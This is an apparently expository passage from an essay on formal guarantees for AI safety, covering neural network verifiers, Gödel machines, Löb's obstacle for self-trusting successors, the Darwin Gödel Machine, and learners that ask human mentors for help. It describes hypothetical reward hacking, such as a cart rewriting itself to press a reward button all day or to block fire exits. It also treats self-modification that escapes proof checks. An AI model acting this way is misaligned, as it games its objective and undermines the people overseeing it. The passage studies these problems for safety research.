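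The verdicts also deserve less trust than a proof checked in Lean. A verifier that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, which the organisers can run, but it supplies no comparable evidence when it reports that a property holds. A mistake of that second kind is found only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, yet one tool received 94 penalties, another received 58, and the winner received one. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held. ACT had received ten penalties on other benchmarks, but there is little way to tell from this one whether it was right, because the designers had already removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that an independent program can check.

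Another weakness is that most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round after every step. If a network's output is very close to the boundary between two labels, the label can depend on which software runs the network.

Some of the competition's problems now include the closed loop. In one set of 80 problems, the tools had to verify that a network keeps a quadrotor (a small four-propeller drone) stable, and two tools settled every case. To make this possible, the designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. Any proof therefore applies to the approximation, and somebody still has to check how well it matches a real drone.

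### A prize for the last bit of a pixel

Hatfield-Dodds offered the $1,000 prize in 2021 to show, with an easy case, how hard it is to prove anything about a large network. Entrants had to train EfficientNet, a standard design of image classifier, to recognise handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. They could choose the network's parameters themselves. A computer stores the brightness of each pixel as an eight-bit number from 0 to 255. Entrants had to prove, without running the network, how much the probability the network gave to any digit could change if one pixel changed only in its last bit, for instance from 200 to 201.

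One reader soon suggested a trick in which the first layers multiply each brightness by such a tiny number that the computer rounds the results for values up to 127 down to zero. The layers then scale up what remains so that every value from 128 up becomes 1. The rest of the network receives a black-and-white picture, which should be enough for recognising digits. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing only the last bit never switches a pixel between black and white. The largest possible change in any probability is therefore exactly zero.

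Hatfield-Dodds found the assumptions fair and offered to pay if the scheme worked in practice, but noted that it was nothing like a safety proof anyone would care about. The proof does not show how an ordinary EfficientNet responds to small changes, because the scheme keeps those changes from reaching this network. The proof also depends on computers rounding tiny values to zero, so it would fail with exact real numbers.

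Still, it is sensible to choose a network that is easy to prove things about. Kosoy told Hatfield-Dodds that people would probably design AI systems with proof in mind, instead of trying to verify systems built only for capability. Bak and Tran's rounding is a serious use of this approach, and they expect it to reduce performance only slightly. The loss can be larger elsewhere. In the competition, one of the classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable labelled 57% of its test pictures correctly, and the winning tool could certify 35%.

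Another reader proposed answering the original question with a general bound, found by calculating from the parameters how much each layer can magnify a change and multiplying the results. The bound is valid for real numbers but grows quickly with depth. If each of 50 layers can at most double a change, the bound allows it to grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, even if the network's output hardly changes. Hatfield-Dodds expected the bounds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to run from minus infinity to infinity, and offered to bet that nobody would produce a comparable proof for a model like GPT-3 by 2040.

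### Shorter proofs from understanding

Such bounds are loose because, like the first bound on the cart's two units, they allow for combinations that never occur. If people knew how a network works, they could rule out those combinations without checking every case. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the procedure that a network's parameters carry out.

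Researchers trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right. The crudest proof requires running the network on every possible list, which means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. But the networks use a simple method: they give most weight to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof based on this fact can rely on checking how the network treats pairs of numbers, and there are far fewer pairs than lists.

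Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network works, and more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. The proofs were limited by noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network that have no identifiable purpose. Any irregularity that isn't analyzed individually has to be given a worst-case bound, and these bounds add up across the network and weaken the guarantee.

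A compact proof is also a good test of an explanation, since a wrong or incomplete explanation won't yield a useful bound. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wilson Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The paper's explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations published by other researchers gave no useful guarantee.

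These are toy networks, and with larger ones the guarantees become less strict. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to certify that small changes to the numbers representing a text won't change the model's next word. The method estimates how far the outputs can move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, sampling showed that some of the certifications were wrong. With a factor of 2, sampling found no errors in 450 tests, but at one size of change the share of cases certified fell from 54% to 40%. Choosing a safety factor because sampling found no errors with it doesn't amount to a proof, though the method may be a good way to estimate how stable a model is.

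### What a sentence does to its reader

If verifiers improved enough to handle a frontier language model, the theorems would concern its outputs. One of the competition's benchmarks shows what they might look like. It includes a small network that recognises when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is a machine, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. A separate language model turns each sentence into a point described by 30 numbers. Researchers generate many rewordings of a question and find the smallest box that contains their points. The verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box as that question.

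The best tools settled all 1,080 questions in this benchmark, proving 418 and refuting 662. But a box imperfectly represents "all the ways of asking this". It contains points that no sentence produces, so some of the refutations may be harmless, and the proofs don't cover rewordings that fall outside it. Nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers. Even if the network recognises the question, the chatbot still has to give an honest answer.

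Bak and Tran could work out whether advice leads to collisions because an aircraft that follows advice obeys a few equations. No such equations exist for a person who reads a language model's reply. Suppose two people type the same question about a painkiller, and the model tells both to take two tablets. The advice helps the one who has taken nothing all day, but it may poison the other, who took the maximum dose an hour ago and didn't mention it. The prompt and output are identical in both cases, so any theorem about only prompts and outputs applies equally to both.

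Omohundro agrees that verifying large transformers directly is unlikely to be practical, so his plan checks each output instead of the AI. But a checker that receives only the question and the reply can't tell the two patients apart either.

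## Agents that act only on proof

Neural network verifiers are separate programs that check a fixed network. The oldest proposal in the theory of agents makes the prover part of the agent itself. The agent may rewrite its own program or build a successor, but only after proving that the change is good. This would matter most for a system that changes too often, or in ways too complicated, for people to check every version.

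### The Gödel machine

The first detailed design came from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any learning program, however mediocre. The other is a proof searcher, which tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs that they are worth making. It starts from axioms that describe:

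- how the hardware carries out each instruction;
- the machine's own initial program, including the proof searcher;
- how the environment may respond to what the machine does;
- the utility function u, which measures expected future success and counts the time spent on proofs as a cost.

The searcher looks for a proof that

> u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the old program).

When the machine finds such a proof, it switches to the rewrite. A rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher and even the utility function, though a new utility function has to be better by the standard of the old one.

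Schmidhuber's main theorem is that if the axioms are consistent, every such switch is globally optimal, meaning that switching now is worth more than waiting for a better rewrite. In the proof, keeping the old program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and true axioms don't prove false statements.

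The theorem doesn't imply that the machine will improve much, because the machine ignores any rewrite whose value it can't prove. Some rewrites should be easy to prove useful, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make. Schmidhuber also imagines an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should leave now without planning the route in detail. That proof relies on the closing time and, implicitly, on the shop being open today.

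Facts like these belong to the environment axioms, which the builders supply. These axioms may describe a completely predictable world, or specify only that the world follows some probability distribution in a set M. In *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, Schmidhuber lists them as "whatever is known about the (probabilistic) environment". He says formal proof makes sense even in an uncertain world, once the machine has the standard axioms of probability. The machine can use those axioms to reason correctly from its assumptions about the shop, but not to find out whether the shop is open.

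Making M very large brings back the difficulty with theorems about every environment. If all that is given is that the true distribution is in M, the machine has to prove the inequality for every member, and a single member for which it fails blocks the rewrite. The builders can instead weight the members by how likely they are. One of Schmidhuber's examples treats environments that take a long time to compute as improbable. Weighting removes the block, but the weights are an assumption about the world.

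The theorem requires only that the axioms be consistent, which is also too weak a condition to make a rewrite good in reality. A Gödel machine driving the cart could take the dry-floor figure for the brakes as an axiom, which is consistent, and prove from it that any extra safety margin wastes time. It would then delete the margin and crash on the wet floor, as argmax did.

The outcome could be worse if the cart first observed how slowly it was braking. A Gödel machine may add its observations to its theorems, and this observation would contradict the axiom. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that any rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, since a surprising observation doesn't contradict a prediction that was less than certain.

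The utility function can also reward the wrong behavior. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Suppose those bits come from a button that customers press when the cart delivers a parcel, and the cart can reach the button. Then a rewrite that makes the cart press the button all day is provably an improvement. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a machine does best by repeating one rewarding action forever, and might delete its proof searcher to save time, but he calls them uninteresting.

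### Löb's theorem and the successor

Schmidhuber argues that the proof justifying a first rewrite already accounts for the risk that a later one will undo its benefit, because the value of switching to a new program includes everything that program will go on to do. Such a proof is hard to find if the new program will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky introduced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). A tiling agent approves successors that decide in the same way it does, and they approve further successors, like identical tiles repeating across a floor.

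The obstacle they met is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, strong enough for arithmetic. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is then

> if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T already proves P. This is surprising, because anyone who relies on T assumes that whatever T proves is true.

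The theorem follows from Gödel's result that consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P but does not prove P. Then we can add "P is false" to T without causing a contradiction, which gives a larger theory, T′. T′ proves that T has no proof of P, since otherwise P would be true. But T has no proof of P exactly when adding "P is false" causes no contradiction, that is, when T′ is consistent. So T′ proves its own consistency, which is impossible.

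Suppose the cart's program takes an action only if T proves the action is safe. One action it evaluates is installing a successor that finds proofs faster but uses the same T and rule.

1. To install the successor, the parent has to prove in T that every action the successor takes will be safe.
2. It can't check the actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. A parent that could work out all its successor's decisions in advance would hardly need a successor.
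3. It does know the successor's rule. So for any action b that the successor takes, it can prove that T proves "b is safe".
4. To get from there to "b is safe", it needs the statement □(b is safe) → (b is safe), for every b.
5. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this statement for every b, T would prove that every action is safe, including driving into the wall at full speed.

So the parent can't approve the successor on these grounds, even though both follow the same rule. Knowing that the successor will find a safety proof gives the parent only the theorem "there is a proof that b is safe". This is weaker than "b is safe", the theorem the parent has when it finds a proof itself, and in T there is no general way to derive the stronger theorem from the weaker one.

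The cart that relearned its route every night didn't face this obstacle. Its safety proof was about a braking rule that no update changed, so the cart didn't have to reason about anyone's proofs. The obstacle appears when updates change the part of the system that judges what is safe.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every P. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because the missing statement is now an axiom. That successor can approve one that uses T₃, but the fifth successor uses T₀ and can't approve a successor of its own.

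Starting at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would delay this for a very long time, and a reviewer of MIRI's research suggested something similar in 2016. Nate Soares, replying for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), agreed that such methods help in a sense. But he said MIRI's aim was to understand why the best available models of reasoning break down when applied to themselves, not to choose a starting number for agents it planned to run. The scheme also has a practical drawback, since no agent in the chain can adopt stronger axioms than its parent had, however good the reasons for them.

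The reviewer also suggested a modular agent that improves some of its parts while they keep certain fairly weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help with this problem. A modular design may still suit the cart, because its owners need a reliable braking rule more than a theory of self-trust.

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) requires the parent to prove only that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. This seems to avoid the obstacle because the successor's rule already guarantees such proofs. The step from "there is a proof" to "it is safe" now falls to the people who built the agent, who had to trust T from outside anyway. Payor notes that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

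Another way is to accept less than proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A parent might be 99.9% sure of its successor's conclusions without paradox, and Soares remarks that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. Paul Christiano and colleagues worked out how a system could have probabilities about its own probabilities without contradicting itself, but a computer couldn't feasibly run the result.

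Probabilities can also change with new evidence, whereas a proof stays valid whatever anyone learns later. Suppose the successor learns something new and rates as 99% safe an action that its parent would have rated 50% safe. The parent needs a general rule for when to defer to an estimate it would not have made itself. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that finding such a rule remained an open problem.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the most developed attempt at this sort of reasoning. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For instance, it should give a very distant digit of π that nobody has computed about the same probability of being a 5 as a 3. Soares explains that simple methods could learn patterns like this one, and other methods could keep probabilities consistent with logical relations between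 statements, but it was hard to combine the two. Logical induction does both by treating probabilities as prices in a betting market. The prices must be set so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This handles many statements about the system's own beliefs, and it is a real advance on saying that the agent "should trust itself". But its guarantees concern the long run. Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem if the first self-modification is the one that matters. The system also has no probability for a full description of its current beliefs, because at any moment it has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing them all would be far longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with this, though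 Demski and colleagues say several other problems remain.

### Agents with nothing to gain from changing

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers to change itself. They do not require a proof before each change.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses you $10, and the most popular decision theories recommend refusing. Before the toss, an agent that follows one of these theories therefore has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.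 An updateless agent has no such reason, because it would already pay.

The easiest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once and whose expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has fixed its response to every possible observation isn't trusting its future self to work anything out.

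Their more interesting theorem covers an agent that makes each decision when it comes up, without knowing what it will decide later. The theorem needs five assumptions, some severe. One is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. Another is that the agent knows how good a future choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

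*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, loosens that last assumption. If the agent's estimate of its future choice may fall short by up to ε, the theorem still holds with the same error, so no self-modification looks better by more than ε. For the agent to lose its incentive to modify itself, ε has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and for all possible modifications together, but the theorem doesn't establish that it will.

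All these theorems also assume that the environment is "fair", roughly meaning that it responds to what the agent does and not to how its program works. They need some such assumption because an environment could reward agents for rewriting themselves. But this is an assumption about the world, and it fails in ordinary life. A warehouse owner might refuse to buy a cart whose software inspectors can't read, however well it drives, and the cart would then do better by rewriting its software so they could. Demski and colleagues present their proofs as sketches, and expect even the improved results they hope for next to be "woefully unrealistic".

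### What ten thousand proofs would preserve

If all these problems were solved, an agent could approve its successor, that successor could approve the next, and so on. Making the chain longer would not add risk because, as Yudkowsky wrote in the 2005 passage that MIRI reprinted, a proof has "no independent sources of failure." He compared rewriting an AI to designing a processor. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but a computer can check such a proof when people choose the intermediate steps. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could manage its own rewrites similarly. AI systems are now that good at deduction, but they have mostly applied it to tasks other than rewriting themselves.

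In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that the reliability of a long proof depends on the logical system being consistent. By 2013 he required the axioms to be true, which is the right condition, as the wet floor example shows. He also limited the claim to certain changes that an AI makes to its own code inside a highly predictable computer chip, where the axioms have a good chance of being true.

A complete solution would certify that each successor keeps its parent's criterion, but not that the criterion is good or that the agent's picture of the world is right. If the first cart's criterion doesn't cover fire exits, the ten-thousandth cart's won't either. Keeping the same criterion could even make things worse, because later versions are better at getting what it rewards. The first cart may have blocked the exit once by accident, but a descendant that has worked out that stopping there saves two seconds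 per delivery will do it every time, even though every rewrite in between had a valid proof.

MIRI used logic as a tool for study, because it is the main tool mathematics has for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". It didn't present the work as a design for a safe AI, and Soares wrote that "practical advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be logic-based". Yudkowsky compared the work to describing a chess machine that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power. That is a long way from building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But he argued that someone who can't describe even the unlimited machine is confused about chess and has no hope of building the practical one.

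A commenter on the 2013 post argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. The commenter added that the Chinese economy also improves itself, and that one could just as well study how to stop its output from falling. Yudkowsky replied that he would be interested in a proof that one economy could build another while keeping certain basic prices fixed. He said that even a wrong model is useful because it lets people state exactly what they can't yet do.

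I think the work made the problem of self-trust precise enough for people to make progress on it. But the commenter's doubts about its relevance look justified today, because the systems that now rewrite their own code are language models, which don't decide by proof.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a system that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement that it first prove each change will help. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice whether a change to an AI system will help. Even a tool for running tests, which seems obviously useful to a programming agent, may suit one setup and confuse the agent in another.

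Their system starts with a single programming agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the code around it. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have that agent read the logs of its own test results, propose an improvement, and write it into its own code.
3. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
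4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These scores are low by 2026 standards, but the language model never changed, so the gains came from the agents' changes to their own code. The system also did better than a version in which the agent making the modifications never improves.

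In 2013, Yudkowsky used almost the same procedure, an evolutionary algorithm that scores each version on test problems, as his example of what not to rely on when a change might cause a catastrophe. A change that causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of getting through 500 tests unnoticed. This hardly mattered in the experiment itself, because Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox under human oversight, and a bad agent wasted only some computing time. But the same procedure would be a poor way to update a machine that can do serious harm the first time it fails.

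Testing also depends on specification adequacy, because the test has to measure the right thing. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on programming tasks is also better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the later systems in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), addresses this by judging an agent by the performance of all its descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original criterion, which counted everything that would follow from a rewrite, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the value instead of proving it.

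Other successors let the agent modify more of the system. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Zhang and colleagues had kept the rules for choosing parents and managing the archive fixed, and left changing them to future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. So self-improving systems are getting closer to the full self-reference of the Gödel machine, but without the proofs that were supposed to make it safe.

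Some of those proofs may now be practical. If a new subroutine provably returns the same output as the old one for every input, then apart from its speed it is as safe as the old one in any environment. The proof needs no model of the environment, and current provers are good at proving statements like this. Schmidhuber's example of doubling a subroutine's speed is a change of this kind. But the changes that raised the scores in the Darwin Gödel Machine were meant to change what the agent does. They included better editing tools, better management of long texts, and having agents review each other's work. Whether such a change helps depends on how a trained language model reacts to it on tasks that nobody has described in advance, so a proof searcher would need axioms about both the model and the tasks.

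## Agents that learn an unknown environment

A Gödel machine needs axioms about its environment before it can act on a proof. A reinforcement learner, a program that uses rewards to learn which actions to take, can start with much less because it finds out about the world by acting in it. Theorists have proved many results about learners that start without knowing which environment they are in. The first of the two tests is whether a result can be proved for a system in an unknown environment, and these results meet it more directly than the theorems about kernels or aircraft do. But an agent can learn some facts only by making mistakes that it may not survive.

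### Two unmarked buttons

Suppose an agent faces two unmarked buttons. One starts a generator that runs forever. The other puts the agent in a trap, a state from which it can never recover. In one possible world the left button leads to the trap, and in another the right button does. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

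As with the earlier pair of doors, one of which hid a bomb, no policy that chooses a button is safe in both worlds. If the machine presses the left button with probability p, its risks in the two worlds are p and 1 − p, so at least one of those risks is 50% or more.

More computing power doesn't help, because the machine observes the same things in both worlds until it presses something. Any calculation it makes from those observations therefore gives the same result in both.

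The machine could also refuse to press either button. Suppose that waiting earns half a point per step, the generator earns one point per step, and the trap earns nothing. Theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward that the best policy for the actual world would have earned, minus what the learner earned. Over T steps, a machine that waits forever is safe and has a regret of T/2. A machine that presses a random button at the start has a regret of either 0 or T, which averages T/2. Every policy has a regret of T/2 when averaged over the two worlds, because pressing a button gains half a point per step compared with waiting in one world and loses the same amount in the other. Learning theorists usually want the regret per step to shrink towards zero as T grows, but here no policy can bring it below one half in both worlds.

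Only information from another source would help, such as a label, a person who knows, experience with similar buttons, or a reason to think that left buttons are usually safe. Most theorems about learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that somebody resets it after each attempt. These assumptions are more realistic for a video game than for a warehouse.

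### Trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines asymptotic optimality, a weaker goal than low regret that might be achievable in a world with traps. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This standard seems very lenient. Even an agent in a trap meets it, because nothing it could do there would work better.

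Their main theorem makes two assumptions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
- In the true environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever. They call this the No Heaven Assumption.

Then for any event E, with probability 1,

> E happens, or E becomes inaccessible.

"Inaccessible" means roughly that after some time the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause E with more than some fixed probability. If E is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to get itself destroyed. A capable agent in the real world that lost this ability would also lose most of its others, so Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated.

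The proof relies on possible worlds that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the cart has driven into the wall at full speed ten times and never does so again. Some computable world matches everything the cart has observed so far, but there an eleventh crash would bring maximal reward forever. The cart's policy is far from optimal in that world, and without making the eleventh run, the cart never gets evidence that it isn't there. An agent that is optimal in every computable world therefore has to make the eleventh run, the twelfth, and so on without end. If each run has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the cart, the cart has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 runs.

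Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that are optimal only on average over time. They add that every asymptotically optimal agent designed so far behaves this way, even in environments that violate the No Heaven Assumption.

The theorem is less discouraging about learning in general than it sounds, because designers don't have to require an agent to be optimal in every computable world, including those that reward crashing. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always earns half a point, while a second action earns nothing until some unknown step and one point after that. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never earn anything. Trying that action is worthwhile early on, but if it still earns nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will is about 1%, and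 another try isn't worth losing the half point. The agent is behaving sensibly, though it may be missing a much larger total reward.

### An agent that respects precedent

If exploring is dangerous, the agent can leave it to somebody who knows the dangers. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that does this while assuming the worst about anything new:

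1. It starts with a list of world-models, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes the world.
2. At each step, it takes the most probable models until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total probability, for instance 95%.
3. It rates each policy by the lowest expected reward under any of those models, and prefers the policy with the highest rating.
4. It hands the decision to a human mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a rating of zero.

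Let E be an event that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

> (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world-model. The agent also gave an initial probability to an altered copy of that model, in which all reward stops forever once E happens, and c is that probability divided by w. If the agent initially found the copy a thousand times less probable than the true model, c is 1/1,000.

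The true model and the altered copy make identical predictions until E happens, so the copy stays exactly c times as probable as the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will keep consulting the copy. In the copy, causing E makes all future reward zero, so the agent does something else, or asks the mentor if it rates no other action above zero.

The theorem handles incomplete specifications unusually well because nobody has to define E. The owners of the first cart didn't think of fire exits, but if their cart had been a pessimistic agent that had never blocked one, the theorem would still have covered blocking one. The only condition on E is that a program could recognise it from the agent's record of actions and observations, within time and memory limits that the designers choose.

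But the agent cannot tell which new events are bad, so the theorem applies equally to the first delivery to a new floor. The mentor has to make that delivery first, after which the agent can discard the models in which such a delivery ends all reward. In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, and one yields twice as much reward as the other, the agent learns to choose that one more than half the time.

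This guarantee can require β to be extremely close to 1. Suppose the agent gave the true model a probability of one in a million, and c is 1/1,000. To keep the risk below 1%, β has to be above 0.99999999999. With β = 0.95, the formula gives 50 million, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, so that the true model becomes more probable before the agent takes over.

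All of this assumes realizability: the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. If it isn't, w is zero and the bound is meaningless. Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption almost harmless by including every world that a computer could simulate, but then no computer could run the agent. A short list of hypotheses makes the agent practical, but it is very hard to believe that such a list includes the true environment.

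### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a list of worlds. Their learner needs only a class of rules that the mentor might be following and a way to tell how similar two situations are. It works like this:

1. Choose a rule from the class, favouring rules that have matched the mentor's past answers, and see what action it recommends.
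2. If the present situation is close to one in which the mentor took that action, take it.
3. Otherwise, ask the mentor and do as the mentor does.
4. Now and then, ask at random anyway, to keep improving the choice of rule.

This is safe under an assumption called local generalization, meaning that when the agent borrows the mentor's action from another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a fixed number L times the distance between the two situations. A cart can satisfy this assumption if its mentor brakes with plenty of room to spare, since the mentor's action at 30 metres from the wall is still safe at 29.9. A mentor who always brakes at the last possible moment breaks the assumption, because coasting is still safe just before that moment but leads to a crash just after it.

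Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, any agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often can meet an environment in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They divide the range of situations into many small sections and let the correct action in each be independent of all the others. There are too many sections to ask about, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the risks accumulate over time to make catastrophe almost certain.

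The positive theorem therefore also requires the mentor's rule to be fairly simple. "Brake whenever the wall is nearer than x metres" qualifies, because a few questions are enough to pin down x. For rules like this one, the theorem assumes as well that no adversary can choose the agent's situations too precisely. Then the agent makes few mistakes, and each costs little because it happens near a situation the mentor has dealt with. If n numbers describe a situation and the agent makes T decisions, the bounds are, leaving out constants and logarithms:

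> extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run: T^(−1/(2n+1))
>
> number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The first bound covers the total risk across all decisions, and it still shrinks towards zero as T grows. This guarantee is much stronger than that of ordinary learning theorems, under which an agent can make any number of mistakes as long as its average loss falls.

The risk shrinks much more slowly as n grows. With n = 1 and a million decisions, the formulas give an extra risk of 1% and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, they give 52% and about 720,000 questions, and reducing the risk to 1% would take 10⁴² decisions. These bounds describe the worst case, and the omitted constants could make them larger or smaller. Ten numbers is very few for describing a situation in an open environment, since a single photograph contains thousands.

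The 2024 theorem covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended it to agents that also have a task, in environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. They prove that the agent's reward per step approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. As far as they know, nobody had proved this before for such environments. Their bounds on the total shortfall in reward and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a state. For ten numbers and a million steps, this is about 530,000. The largest possible shortfall is a million, so the bound guarantees little. They describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and the algorithm as not ready for practical use.

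The agent also has to observe everything relevant and measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to do. The two patients' questions about a painkiller are identical, so the distance between them is zero. An agent that had seen the mentor answer one patient would confidently give the other the same answer, even if that patient needed a different one.

### As safe as the mentor

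In the 2024 theorem, "regret" means the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. So the theorem guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision, it has about a 90% chance of making a million decisions without causing one. An agent with a regret of 1% then has at least an 89% chance. If the mentor has a 20% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the theorem guarantees the agent a chance of only 19%.

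Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe. Their examples of mentors are a doctor who supervises AI surgeons and a driver who can take over from an autonomous car. Here people already have evidence about how safe the mentor is, and the theorem lets them apply it to the machine. No such evidence exists for a mentor who supervises an AI on tasks that no human has done.

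The 2024 theorem also compares the agent with the mentor only in the situations the agent gets into. If the agent has already reached a situation from which even the mentor couldn't escape, the regret from then on is zero. The 2025 theorem avoids this by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor, so an early mistake counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

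Both theorems treat the mentor's answer as immediate. A cart moving at 10 m/s covers 20 metres while a person thinks for two seconds.

Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a complicated and dangerous course of action because it would never occur to them, yet fail to recognise the danger if a machine proposed it. This is a reason to have the mentor choose actions, as in all these designs, rather than approve or veto the agent's ideas. It also implies that the agent inherits the mentor's safety only while it stays close to what the mentor would do.

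### The most worrying plausible theory

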